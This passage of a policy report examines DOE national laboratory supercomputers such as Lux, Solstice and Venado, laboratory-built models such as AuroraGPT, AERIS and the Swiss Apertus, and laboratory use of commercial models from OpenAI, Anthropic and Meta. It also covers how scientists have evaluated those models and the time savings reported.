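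| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 from Nvidia | Due in 2026; no opening announced | DOE, Nvidia and Oracle; split not announced | Owner not announced | Split not announced |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 from Nvidia | Planned; no date | Private investors are to play a large part | Owner not announced | DOE and industry; split not announced |
| Doudna, Berkeley | Nvidia; number not announced | Due by the end of 2026 | DOE, under a contract with Dell | Berkeley's computing centre will run it | Mainly DOE-supported researchers |

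Lux is the only one of these with reasonably clear terms. Gina Tourassi, who heads computing at Oak Ridge, told GovCIO Media & Research that the laboratory leases the machine and supplies data, space, power and cooling. AMD pays part of the cost, and HPE contributed $37 million in kind, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026).

OLCF measures time on Lux in node-hours, and each node has eight chips. Half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to Genesis. The rest are for sale, and a customer must buy at least 175,000 over six months. AMD will use some of this paid share to develop and test its products and offer some to other partners. At 35% of peak, the Genesis half could supply about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, less than a fifth of the compute needed to train Grok 4.

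HPE will build Discovery with AMD's more advanced MI430X chips, and the computer will replace Frontier as Oak Ridge's flagship. Electronics360 describes Discovery as a more traditional purchase than Lux, though DOE announced both as part of the same $1 billion of public and private investment.

Doudna is also fairly conventional. DOE announced the contract with Dell in May 2025, several months before the deals for Lux and Solstice. The machine should have more than ten times the performance of Perlmutter, the Berkeley centre's current flagship, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Meet Dario Gil* (2026). It will run simulations and train scientific models.

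Equinox and Solstice are the least certain. In *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (October 2025), the Department of Energy promised that work on Equinox would start immediately. But Argonne National Laboratory's undated web page *Next-Generation AI Systems* describes both machines as "in the planning stages". Lockwood finds it unclear who is paying for Solstice, where it will stand and what research it is for. Nvidia expects scientists to be able to train frontier models on the two machines, according to FedScoop's *Nvidia, Oracle to build Energy Department's largest AI supercomputer* (2025).

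In July 2026 Argonne asked companies and universities how they might help build and finance a centre with 100,000 chips. The centre needs at least $6 billion of private investment in the first 18 months, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026). Smith (2026) reports in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* that Nvidia has agreed to supply chips as an "anchor partner". The size, site and chipmaker match Solstice, so this is probably the same machine or a new version of the plan. Either way, Argonne was still looking for most of the money nine months after DOE announced Solstice.

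Smaller gifts will not fill that gap. Microsoft has promised Genesis $60 million, of which $40 million is cloud computing and AI credits spread over three years. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, calls this "a mere drop in the bucket". The gift is useful to research teams that need a few hundred chips, but it would pay for only a small part of a frontier training run.

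### How DOE made the deals

At an Nvidia conference in October 2025, Wright told reporters that he had contacted companies himself, offered them the laboratories' land and scientists, and asked for a deal that would benefit both sides. In May 2026, he told another audience that "we don't go through a long process". When the Department of Energy announced the Oak Ridge machines, it said that Discovery came from a competitive procurement and called Lux the first example of a "new commonsense approach".

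The new approach seems to be faster, although comparing Lux with Argonne's Aurora is unfair. Lux opened about a year after DOE announced it, despite a delay of several months. Aurora was originally due in 2018 and did not reach its promised speed until May 2024, but Tom's Hardware's *Aurora supercomputer is now fully operational, available to researchers* attributes the delays to Intel, which cancelled one chip and was late with another. A quicker contract would not have prevented either problem. Lux is also much smaller and uses chips that AMD was already selling.

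DOE's faster approach leaves outsiders without competing bids to show whether half of Lux's time is a fair return for what DOE puts in, including power and staff. DOE did not answer when E&E News asked how much of the $1 billion it would pay. *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs* reports that laboratory spokespeople also gave no further details about who was funding the new machines (Zhang, 2025). Some prices may be legitimate trade secrets, but DOE could publish the public contribution and each side's share of the time without revealing them.

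Senator Elizabeth Warren has criticised DOE's growing dependence on Nvidia. Nvidia bought SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, the software that schedules jobs on many supercomputers. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren warned that the purchase could give Nvidia an unfair advantage in government systems. Even Lux, whose chips come from Nvidia's rival AMD, uses Slurm. The risk is limited because Slurm is open source, so a laboratory can keep and modify its own copy, but it would need staff to maintain it.

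CASC (2026), a coalition of 112 academic computing organisations, asked Argonne to reserve an affordable share of its privately financed centre for researchers and students, including those at smaller institutions, and to let small institutions book time together. These are reasonable requests for a centre on public land, but investors cannot sell the hours given to universities.

### Why having the chips is not enough

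Training a frontier model takes nearly all of a very large machine for weeks or months, but DOE's supercomputers are meant to serve many users at once. Several hundred projects share Frontier and Aurora. Oak Ridge and Argonne assign about 60% of the time on these machines through a yearly open competition called INCITE, and most of the rest through smaller programmes. If Oak Ridge gave all of Frontier to one model for three years, researchers who use it to study fusion, climate or new materials would lose access for that time.

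Lux has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its first Genesis projects include designing fusion plants, forecasting river flow and building a "factory" for small models of materials. Each could produce useful results with a modest share of the machine.

Many of the laboratories' computers are also better suited to simulation than to AI. Rounding errors build up over the billions of small steps a simulation may take, so scientists usually store each number in 64 bits. AI training can use much less precise numbers. One of Lux's chips does 5 petaflops with 8-bit numbers but only 78 teraflops with 64-bit numbers, about a sixty-fourth as much.

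The TOP500, the usual ranking of supercomputers, measures 64-bit arithmetic, so it is a poor guide to how well a machine can train a model. Lux entered the list in fourteenth place in November 2026 with about a sixth of Frontier's score, although it would train a language model faster than Frontier.

Chipmakers now design mainly for AI. Nvidia (2026) advertises a rack of its newest chips that does more than 7 exaflops for AI and 5 petaflops of native 64-bit arithmetic. *Ride the Wave* warns that this shift could harm traditional scientific computing. The laboratories have little power to resist it because they buy so few chips compared with AI companies. *HPC In An AI World* (2026) says, "We in HPC [high-performance computing] are poor and our market is small." The trend would make it easier to train models on future DOE machines, but DOE still needs accurate simulations, especially to maintain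 nuclear weapons without testing them.

OLCF allows export-controlled data on Lux but not classified work, so NNSA would have to train on its weapons data elsewhere, perhaps on El Capitan or on Mission, a computer that Los Alamos expects from HPE and Nvidia in 2027. Los Alamos has said that Mission depends on money Congress has yet to approve.

Solstice is the only announced machine that could train a frontier model quickly, and DOE may not control enough of its time. If DOE received half of the machine's time, as at Lux, a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would use nearly half of DOE's yearly share, not counting experiments. An industrial partner might also refuse to give up the whole machine for three months while its own customers waited. If DOE wants to keep the option of training a frontier model, it needs to secure the right to long, uninterrupted use of Solstice before it signs the final contract.

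## What public laboratories have trained so far

The national laboratories have built at least one scientific model that rivals the best in its field, but their general language models have not come close to the frontier. Argonne planned AuroraGPT models with 400 billion weights or more and has finished one with 7 billion. Swiss public institutions released a larger model, Apertus, in 2025. It has 70 billion weights but was well behind the leading American models at release.

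### AuroraGPT

Argonne set up AuroraGPT as a pilot for the kind of general scientific model that FASST's planners wanted. An early press report, TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all*, described a trillion-parameter model being trained on 256 of the roughly 10,000 nodes of Argonne's Aurora supercomputer, each of which has six AI chips. ALCF's *AuroraGPT*, a case study by the laboratory's computing facility, describes a more cautious plan for a series of models, starting at 8 billion parameters and rising to 400 billion or more.

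Argonne's internal research fund paid for AuroraGPT, according to a slide presentation (Thakur, 2025, *AuroraGPT*). The team wanted to find out whether scientific papers and data would make a language model better at science than web text alone. It planned to use about 100 million papers and wrote software that estimates how hard each PDF is to read, then picks a suitable program to convert it.

Scientific databases were harder to use because a language model learns from text. The team turned database records into sentences with a simple template, but the results were so repetitive that a model would memorise them. The team then had existing language models write a short account of each record, with instructions to stick to the facts in it.

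For AuroraGPT itself, the team adapted the design of Meta's Llama 3 by resizing its inner layers to suit Aurora's Intel chips, then trained the model on 2 trillion tokens. Training the result, which ALCF calls AuroraGPT-7B-2T, took about 8 × 10²² FLOP, which Oak Ridge's Lux could supply in a little over three hours. Thakur also gives 2 trillion tokens as the size of Dolma, a collection of general text, so the model may have learned little from the scientific papers that were the reason for the project.

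Argonne's accounts of the project give no test scores that would allow a comparison with commercial models. In September 2025, Argonne was also offering its researchers a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, nearly 60 times as many as AuroraGPT has.

### AuroraGPT's place in Argonne's inference service

Researchers can use AuroraGPT through the ALCF Inference Service, which runs models on Argonne's own machines. Argonne began operating the service in 2025, and Nextgov/FCW's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026) reported its public launch in May 2026. The service accepts requests in the formats OpenAI and Anthropic use, so scientists can often switch an existing program to it by changing a web address. Staff at eight other national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Livermore, can sign in with their usual credentials, according to ALCF.

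*ALCF Inference Service* (Salim, 2026) gives the catalogue as of August. The general-purpose models come from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Arcee AI and the French company Mistral. AuroraGPT is in a separate list of scientific models, with one for astronomy and several for genomes and particle physics, so Argonne does not present it as a substitute for the companies' models.

The catalogue offers four fine-tuned versions of AuroraGPT. Three were already listed in September 2025, and their names appear to date them to January and February of that year. The selection of company models has changed much more since September, with new models from Google, Nvidia and Mistral.

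By September 2025 the service had handled 8.7 million requests and generated more than 10 billion tokens, but Thakur does not break these figures down by model. A webinar from ALCF (2025) gives a small hint about demand. That December, the facility offered only two chat models on Metis, one of the service's clusters, and kept both permanently loaded. One was from OpenAI and the other from Meta.

The service is useful regardless of who made the models. ChemGraph, a program that plans and runs molecular simulations, uses it to interpret a chemist's request and call the right software. Argonne's help assistant, AskALCF, uses it to answer questions about the laboratory's computers from their documentation. ALCF argues that its models are more stable than those hosted by a company.

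That argument is right about the weights, but a researcher on a shared service still depends on whoever runs it. The 2025 catalogue included five Qwen chat models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the August 2026 catalogue lists none. A team that needs one model for a long project would be safer keeping its own copy or getting a written commitment from Argonne.

### Speed tests and finished models

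Some of the largest models in the laboratories' presentations come from tests of training speed. Engineers run these tests because training large models takes so much memory. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) count at least 16 bytes for every weight: two for the weight itself, two for its latest correction, four for a more precise copy, and eight for running averages that guide later corrections. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs at least 16 terabytes. Each half of an Aurora chip has 64 gigabytes, so the model would fill at least 250 halves before processing any text.

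The chips then have to exchange partial results continually, and a poor division of the work leaves them idle. Engineers test different divisions by training a model briefly with each and measuring how many tokens it processes per second. These short runs are necessary preparation, but the resulting models have seen too little text to be of much use.

Vooturi and colleagues at Intel trained several models on Aurora, the largest with 220 billion weights. Using 32 times as many chips made its training about 29 times faster, which is a good result. They only wanted to show that the method worked for a model of that size, so they stopped after 100 billion tokens, a fortieth of their dataset.

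Researchers finished training a model with 7 billion weights on Aurora, using all 4 trillion tokens. It scored 47.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, where guessing would score 25%. OLMoE, a model of the same design from the nonprofit institute Ai2, scored 50.5%. Researchers can therefore use Aurora to train a sound model to completion, though this one is much smaller than one might expect from the speed tests.

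Oak Ridge's trillion-parameter experiments on Frontier, now several years old, count as speed tests. The training software that Shaun Gleason described to senators improved how the work is divided among chips. The laboratory has not released a finished trillion-parameter language model. To produce one, its staff would still have had to assemble the data, keep thousands of chips working together for months, and do the post-training.

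### Apertus, a public model from Switzerland

Apertus is the closest thing to a real test of whether public institutions can do all of this. ETH Zurich, EPFL (the federal technology institute in Lausanne) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained both versions on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English. They used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Alps, a supercomputer that climate scientists and other researchers also use.

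Pretraining the larger model took about three months and more than 6 million chip-hours. It used about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or an eightieth of the estimate for Grok 4. The project has not published its full cost, but electricity alone came to more than a million Swiss francs, according to SATW's *Compliant by design*. At $2 to $4 per chip-hour, renting the chips would have cost $12 million to $24 million, not counting failed experiments or the time of more than 100 scientists.

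The Swiss team published the model's weights, training code, intermediate versions and the means to reconstruct the training data. It excluded text from websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect it, even when older datasets already contained that text. It also changed the training method to stop the model from reproducing its sources word for word. A laboratory learning to train a large model could study this record, which is far more detailed than any company's.

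*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulties of training language models on a shared scientific machine. When the team checked which websites had opted out, internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack. This risked getting the centre's addresses blocked, which would have cut off other scientists too. Converting the text to tokens slowed the shared storage for everyone. During training, reading speeds varied so much that the team had to move 63 terabytes of data to faster disks. To meet the release deadline, staff temporarily reassigned parts of Alps from other uses.

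DOE's shared supercomputers would probably present similar problems. Laboratories may also have trouble training with 8-bit numbers. The Swiss team used 16-bit numbers, and an experiment with 8-bit numbers failed, according to Heise's *Apertus tested*. A laboratory that also had to use 16-bit numbers would need about twice the time given by estimates that assume 8-bit training.

The finished model was respectable but clearly weaker than companies' models of the same size, even though those models dated from 2024. Hernández-Cano and colleagues give these scores, in percent:

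| Model | Developer | General language understanding | Regional knowledge, 44 languages | MMLU before post-training | MMLU after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | 67.5 | 57.0 | 65.2 | 69.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Ai2 (nonprofit) | 67.7 | 50.6 | 71.9 | 77.9 |
| Llama 70B (3.1 before post-training, 3.3 after) | Meta | 67.3 | 64.1 | 75.9 | 87.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | 69.8 | 69.7 | 83.3 | 86.6 |

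Apertus matched Llama on general language understanding but was 18 points behind on MMLU after post-training. It was even weaker in mathematics and programming. Part of the reason is that most of its rivals had gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which the Swiss team had not yet tried.

The restrictions on data probably hurt as well, but they do not explain everything. OLMo 2 is also fully open and has less than half as many weights, yet it beat Apertus on MMLU by a wide margin, though Apertus did better on regional knowledge. Apertus also gained unusually little from its larger size. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion weights raised its MMLU score before post-training by less than 4 points, compared with more than 12 for Llama. This suggests that the Swiss team could have trained a better model with the same computing power.

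### What happened to Apertus in 2026

Some early users called Apertus "unusable". Philippe Cudré-Mauroux, a computer scientist at the University of Fribourg, replied that they had mistaken it for a Swiss ChatGPT, when it is a base on which others can build products, according to Swissinfo's *Apertus critics “misunderstand” Swiss AI model*. This is a fair defence, but the Llama and Qwen models are also bases for products, and better ones for most purposes.

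The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. It trained the larger existing model on another 2 trillion tokens and the smaller on another 4 trillion, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The new version accepts images and audio, can reason before it answers, and handles about 262,000 tokens at once, four times as many as before. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* defers benchmark scores to a later report.

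*Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports four million downloads of Apertus and at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino has chosen the model to translate administrative documents, including sensitive files from its migration office, without sending them to a company. Singapore's national AI programme built a version for Southeast Asian languages, partly because it could check the model's training data.

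Other users are less satisfied. The Zurich agency Liip found that Apertus 1.5 gives more useful answers than the original version but is still worse than commercial models at keeping to its sources. Liip has not used Apertus in client work. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a company that uses Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch.

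Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (CSCS, 2026). The next full version is due in 2027. Ticino's experience may be more relevant to DOE. A public model well behind the frontier can still do a narrow job on confidential documents, but a laboratory could do the same job with a company's open-weight model.

### AERIS and other scientific models

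The laboratories have done better with models for a single scientific field, such as Argonne's weather model, AERIS. Its input is the state of the world's weather at one moment, on a grid of about a million points roughly 30 kilometres apart (Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues, *AERIS*, 2025). For each point, the model receives the temperature, wind, humidity and altitude at 13 pressure levels in the atmosphere, plus five surface measurements such as sea temperature. It also receives the incoming sunlight and a map of land and sea.

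AERIS predicts how much each of these 70 values will change over the next 6 or 24 hours. The software adds the predicted change to the current weather and feeds the result back in to forecast the following period. AERIS is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it in steps into a plausible answer. Starting from different noise gives a different forecast, so forecasters can produce a set of 50, called an ensemble, and see how much they differ.

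Argonne trained AERIS on weather from 1979 to 2018 and tested it on 2020. One of the measures was the continuous ranked probability score, for which lower is better:

score = average of |*X* − *y*| − ½ × average of |*X* − *X*′|

Here *y* is the observed outcome, and *X* and *X*′ are forecasts picked at random from the ensemble. The first term penalises error, and the second rewards spread within the ensemble so that a model does not score worse for representing its uncertainty accurately.

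On this score and on the error of the average forecast, AERIS matched or beat the ensemble system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, one of the best conventional systems. It was competitive with Google DeepMind's GenCast, especially in the first three days and after day ten. It also simulated realistic weather for 90 days, while GenCast becomes unstable after about two weeks. In one case study, AERIS predicted the track of Hurricane Laura a week ahead with little error.

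AERIS understates the uncertainty in its forecasts, however, because the forecasts in an ensemble resemble each other more than they should. It would also need further training before a weather service could use it. The scientific results all come from a version with 1.3 billion weights. Argonne built versions with up to 80 billion weights and used them to show how fast Aurora could train such models, reaching 10.2 exaflops with a 40-billion-weight version. Training even a 13-billion-weight version properly would take about a week on the whole machine. Oak Ridge's weather model ORBIT reached 113 billion weights, but Hatanpää and colleagues cite it for its size and speed, which do not show that it forecasts better.

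ALCF describes fusion research models that take in a stream of measurements from a running experiment and predict disruptions, in which the hot plasma suddenly escapes control. With enough warning, operators can prevent damage to the machine. ALCF does not report how many disruptions the models catch, how early they catch them, or how often they raise false alarms, so this example shows what the laboratories want from a domain model but not how well they have done.

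AERIS shows that a laboratory can compete with a leading AI company when the model is small and the scientists understand the problem. It is weaker evidence about the value of DOE's own data, since its training data came from the European Centre and are open to everyone. Specialists also have no obvious advantage in tasks that consist of reading and writing. In 2024, astronomers tested language models on 4,425 questions drawn from review articles in their field. Thakur reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model, did best.

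### ModCon and Genesis Agent Skills

Under Genesis, most shared work on models goes through ModCon, a consortium Argonne leads with a $30 million award. DOE says ModCon will build "self-improving" models, but much of what DOE has described so far is supporting work rather than the models themselves. Berkeley Lab lists four core teams, one each for developing reusable AI methods, fitting AI into scientific work, setting data standards, and speeding up agreements with companies and universities.

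The first of these teams, BASE, is building software agents that turn raw scientific data into training material. It is also building the Genesis Mission Proving Ground, a set of tests of whether models and agents are robust and produce scientifically valid results. The tests could be ModCon's most valuable product, because DOE could use them to compare any company's model with its own.

In October 2026 the consortium and the American Science Cloud published their first shared resources, Genesis Agent Skills, a free package of instructions and workflows for AI coding tools. It covers subjects such as data governance, safety and multi-agent systems. In ExecutiveGov's example, a researcher asks a coding assistant to check a program for safety, and the request can trigger the assistant to follow a procedure that laboratory experts have validated.

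The package is a sensible way to spread the laboratories' expertise, and it will remain useful when better models appear. But it contains no model, so how well it works depends on the coding assistant, which a researcher will usually get from a company.

### Inability, or lack of a serious attempt

This record may mean that the laboratories cannot train competitive general models. They announced a model with a trillion parameters but delivered one with 7 billion, and DOE has since left the pretraining of Genesis-Science-1 to Arcee AI. The record may also mean that nobody ever paid for a serious attempt. AuroraGPT depended on Argonne's internal research fund and on computer time that its team had to compete for with other scientists. Congress did not pass FASST. The $150 million for AI models in the July 2025 budget law was mainly for cleaning and preparing scientific data, according to Zhang.

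No national laboratory has had a budget close to the cost of even the final training run of a frontier model, so AuroraGPT's small size is very weak evidence about what a well-funded laboratory could do.

Lack of money is a poorer explanation for the absence of a good mid-sized model. Arcee AI trained Trinity Large for about $20 million and says it worked up to that model in six months through a series of increasingly large runs. ModCon's award was bigger, though it also has to fund a lot of other work. Argonne also had enough chips. At the speed AERIS reached, Aurora could do the arithmetic for a model like Apertus in about a week, or perhaps a few weeks if the software were less efficient. Argonne and DOE evidently chose to use the machine and staff for other priorities, which is defensible.

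Apertus is also evidence that money and chips might not be enough. The Swiss team had a reasonable amount of both but still produced a model far weaker than others of the same size. Companies had by then trained several generations of models and learned from each. Cudré-Mauroux blames low Swiss spending on AI, and more money would have paid for more experiments. But a US laboratory's first model would probably have similar weaknesses.

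DOE could test a laboratory's ability to train a competitive model before deciding whether to pay for a frontier one. It could give one laboratory perhaps $50 million and a few weeks of Aurora's time to train a model with about 70 billion parameters, then compare it with the best open-weight models of that size on the Proving Ground's tests. If the model came close, a larger attempt would be easier to justify. If it fell as far short as Apertus did, DOE would have good reason to leave general pretraining to companies, but it would still have a team that understands how such models are made.

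## Commercial models on laboratory computers

Scientists at the national laboratories already use companies' models to write code, search the literature and analyse data, and the three nuclear weapons laboratories share one model for secret work. The public evidence does not show that the laboratories need their own frontier model for these tasks. But that evidence is thin, because the laboratories and companies have published many figures on access to the models but very few on how well they work.

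### How OpenAI's model reached a classified computer

Venado is a supercomputer at Los Alamos with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with an AI accelerator. It opened in April 2024 for unclassified research, but the laboratory had always planned to move it to a secure network, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025).

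On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI would install its latest reasoning models on Venado and that researchers from Livermore and Sandia would share them. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* adds that Microsoft would help install the model, which would be o1 or another in the same series.

Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, a successor to o1. Scientists at first used the model for many kinds of research. According to Vox, Venado moved to the classified network in August. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that the machine had moved "earlier this year" and was now running o3 for national security work. The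 process took seven months from the agreement, which was quick largely because the laboratory already had the computer.

Los Alamos lists studies of ageing plutonium and of safeguards against biological threats among Venado's new uses. In NNSA (2025), the agency's acting head, Teresa Robbins, mentions analysing diagnostic data, improving the design of experiments and running facilities. These are uses of Venado or of NNSA's AI work in general, and neither list includes a result from o3.

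Some of Venado's best-known work uses physics programs and does not need a language model. For example, Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that staff can give a simulated weapon a "disease" and then blow it up in a thousand different ways. A model like o3 can help scientists write these programs, set up the runs and interpret the output. Staff use it from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT.

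Grider also said that demand was overwhelming and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". Weapons scientists have other tools and would probably not have adopted a useless one. However, people can like a tool that often misleads them, and Los Alamos does not appear to have published figures on o3's accuracy or the time it saves.

Vox reports that the move cut off several unclassified projects on Venado, which is one reason Los Alamos is buying two new machines, Mission for weapons research and Vision for more open science. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* gives expected full deployment dates of 2027 and 2028.

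### What isolation protects

Venado has no internet connection, which is much stronger protection than a promise in a contract. OpenAI's o3 cannot send scientists' questions or data to the company, and the company cannot change the model or switch it off remotely.

Isolating a network offers less protection against a disloyal employee or malicious software that someone carries in on a drive. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that isolated networks are still open to cyberattack and that the less restricted systems around them may be easier targets. Staff often prepare data and develop models on those systems, so an intruder looking for a company's AI secrets might also learn something about nuclear work. Model weights are also worth stealing, so when Los Alamos accepted o3, it became responsible for protecting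 OpenAI's secrets as well as its own.

An isolated model can still make mistakes, including any that its developer trained into it. If staff fine-tune it on secret documents, it might reveal their contents to a user who has a clearance but no right to see those documents. A model that the laboratory trained itself would have the same two problems.

The public announcements do not specify whether Los Alamos staff may inspect or fine-tune the weights the laboratory holds, or keep them if the agreement ends. OpenAI kept some say over how scientists use the model, since its researchers with security clearances were to give "careful and selective review of use cases", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Vox describes data from past nuclear tests as training data for AI, but does not report that anyone has trained o3 on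 that data. The laboratory may therefore control where the model runs, by hosting it on Venado, without being free to adapt it.

### How an installed model ages

The copy of o3 on Venado stays the same until someone replaces it. *FrontierScience* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports that in November 2023 GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions mentioned earlier, while human experts scored 70%. Two years later GPT-5.2 scored 92%. A laboratory that had installed GPT-4 and kept it would have fallen 53 points behind. Multiple-choice questions are a crude measure of usefulness in research, but researchers would notice a gap that large in their daily work.

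There is no public sign that Los Alamos has replaced o3. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (December 2025) mentions "advanced reasoning models" on Venado without naming them. Vox named only o3 in April 2026, and a Los Alamos fact sheet from August describes Venado without naming any model. The laboratory may have installed a newer model without announcing it. If it has not, its weapons scientists are using a model well over a year old, while OpenAI's customers outside the laboratory have GPT-6 Astra.

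Secrecy alone does not force an agency to use old models. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced that it was bringing companies' frontier AI onto its classified networks (Breaking Defense, 2026). The same article cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos before the model's public release.

Nuclear weapons data need separate arrangements because the law puts them in their own category, Restricted Data. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service, set up with Amazon Web Services, that is the first authorised across the agency to process secret Restricted Data. It is to house NNSA's first Genesis projects. The service could make it easier to give weapons scientists newer models, though the announcement does not name any model that runs on it.

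An in-house model would age just as quickly, and the laboratory would have to pay for another training run to replace it. A laboratory with a cooperative supplier would need only another delivery of weights.

### Claude for staff, and Meta's models at the beamline

Most laboratory work is not secret, and a hosted model is simpler for it. In July 2025 Livermore extended Anthropic's Claude to its whole staff of about 10,000, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*. In February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* reported at the time that Berkeley Lab also offered Claude.

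In *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government*, Anthropic promised agencies "continuous updates as new capabilities are released". A Livermore scientist could therefore have had a newer model for routine email than for classified weapons research.

Anthropic's statement on the government offer also claims that 10,000 scientists and researchers at Livermore "use Claude daily". That would be nearly everyone who works there, so the figure is more likely the number of people with access. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LLNL students, mentors put agentic AI tools to work at cross-laboratory clinic* reports that nearly 100 people from Livermore attended a training day on AI agents in July 2026, but attendance shows interest, not whether the agents did good work.

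*Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (2025) examines AI use at Argonne, drawing on 80 survey responses, interviews with staff and eight months of logs from Argo, the laboratory's internal AI service. The logs recorded who used which model, when, and how long the questions and answers were. They left out the text, which is good for privacy but means that nobody can use the logs to check whether the answers were right.

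Berkeley Lab leads SYNAPS-I, a project of five laboratories and 60 researchers that uses companies' models in a third way. It downloads open weights and retrains them on its own data. The project analyses images from X-ray and neutron facilities and could have uses in energy, semiconductors and medicine, according to Berkeley Lab's *How a machine learning pipeline could accelerate innovation* (2026). Some of these facilities' detectors once took a picture every six seconds and now take 100,000 a second, far too many for people to examine.

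Meta (2026) describes how two of its models work together. DINOv3, which learned visual patterns from unlabelled images, identifies and locates each structure in the sample, and SAM 3 draws a precise boundary around it. The team fine-tuned both models on images from DOE's facilities and runs them on 300 Nvidia chips at supercomputing centres. A scientist gets a labelled three-dimensional picture about 15 minutes later, in time to change the experiment while it is still running.

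In one test, the team scanned grapevine stems during a drought and used the models to find which water-carrying vessels had dried out. Meta had trained the models on everyday photographs, so the laboratories got a useful scientific tool without pretraining one. However, these are image models, so scientists could not use them to plan an experiment or repair a simulation.

Open weights let the team change the models without asking Meta and run them close to the instruments without waiting for a cloud service. Meta goes further, arguing that this work depends on open weights because laboratories keep unpublished data on government machines. That claim is too broad, given that Livermore bought hosted access for its entire staff.

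### A day of testing by 1,500 scientists

The largest trial of commercial models at the laboratories was the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam on 28 February 2025. OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”* reports that about 1,500 scientists at nine sites brought more than 4,000 research questions and wrote more than 20,000 prompts. That is about 13 prompts per scientist and five per question, which is enough to form a first impression of the models but not to carry out a research project.

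Nearly 250 people from Los Alamos and Sandia tried OpenAI and Anthropic models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7, on problems from their own fields and judged the answers, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025). Russell Bent, a mathematician at Los Alamos, asked a model to summarise published ways of optimising natural gas networks. It found many of them, then wrote code he could add directly to his own. Kipton Barros, who works on theoretical physics, found the models good for learning about unfamiliar fields but still worried about their reliability. Plata and Yazak's *It's Time to Jam* quotes Paul Baity of Brookhaven, who had found ChatGPT good at small programs "with the caveat that it sometimes makes mistakes".

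The scientists' opinions are useful because they know their own problems well. But the organisers did not compare them with colleagues working without AI, and people who volunteer for such a day may be unusually keen on AI. Argonne National Laboratory's *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session* promised data on performance across realistic tasks and an early estimate of the benefits. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2025) promised a follow-up report. OpenAI's and the laboratories' accounts of the day do not include the share of correct answers or the time saved.

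The rules for the data may discourage frank publication. Under Argonne National Laboratory's terms (2025), the companies may train their models on the approved collection of questions and answers. They also take part in reviewing any publication based on it, for a period still to be decided. DOE should let companies review evaluations of their own products only for factual errors and trade secrets.

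### Argonne's own evaluation method

Argonne has a better plan for measuring usefulness. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of test that Argonne staff developed or adapted as part of AuroraGPT. Multiple-choice questions test a model's knowledge, and open questions, including programming tasks, test its reasoning. In "lab-style" experiments, researchers closely observe a model doing realistic work, such as solving equations or designing a way to save a simulation's progress. In "field-style" experiments, many scientists use a model on their own problems, and software summarises their ratings.

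More than 100 researchers have taken part in field-style sessions. The sessions can reveal a model's strengths and weaknesses, but they rely on volunteers' own ratings, which cannot measure how much time a model saves. Cappello and colleagues noted in early 2025 that thorough tests of language models on whole scientific tasks were still rare.

Argonne's staff developed these tests without a frontier model of their own, which supports the view that a laboratory can judge such models without building one.

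### Measured time savings

Two projects reported large savings in 2026. In one, DOE used AI in March to turn a safety analysis of a high-temperature gas reactor into a draft licence application, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. The other involved the vine images. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) provides a useful comparison, an estimate for workers in general.

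| Work | Time without AI | Time with AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting 208 pages of a reactor licence application | Four to six weeks for a team | One day | One test, reported by DOE |
| Labelling one scan in a series of vine images | A month for an expert | 15 minutes | One project, reported by Meta |
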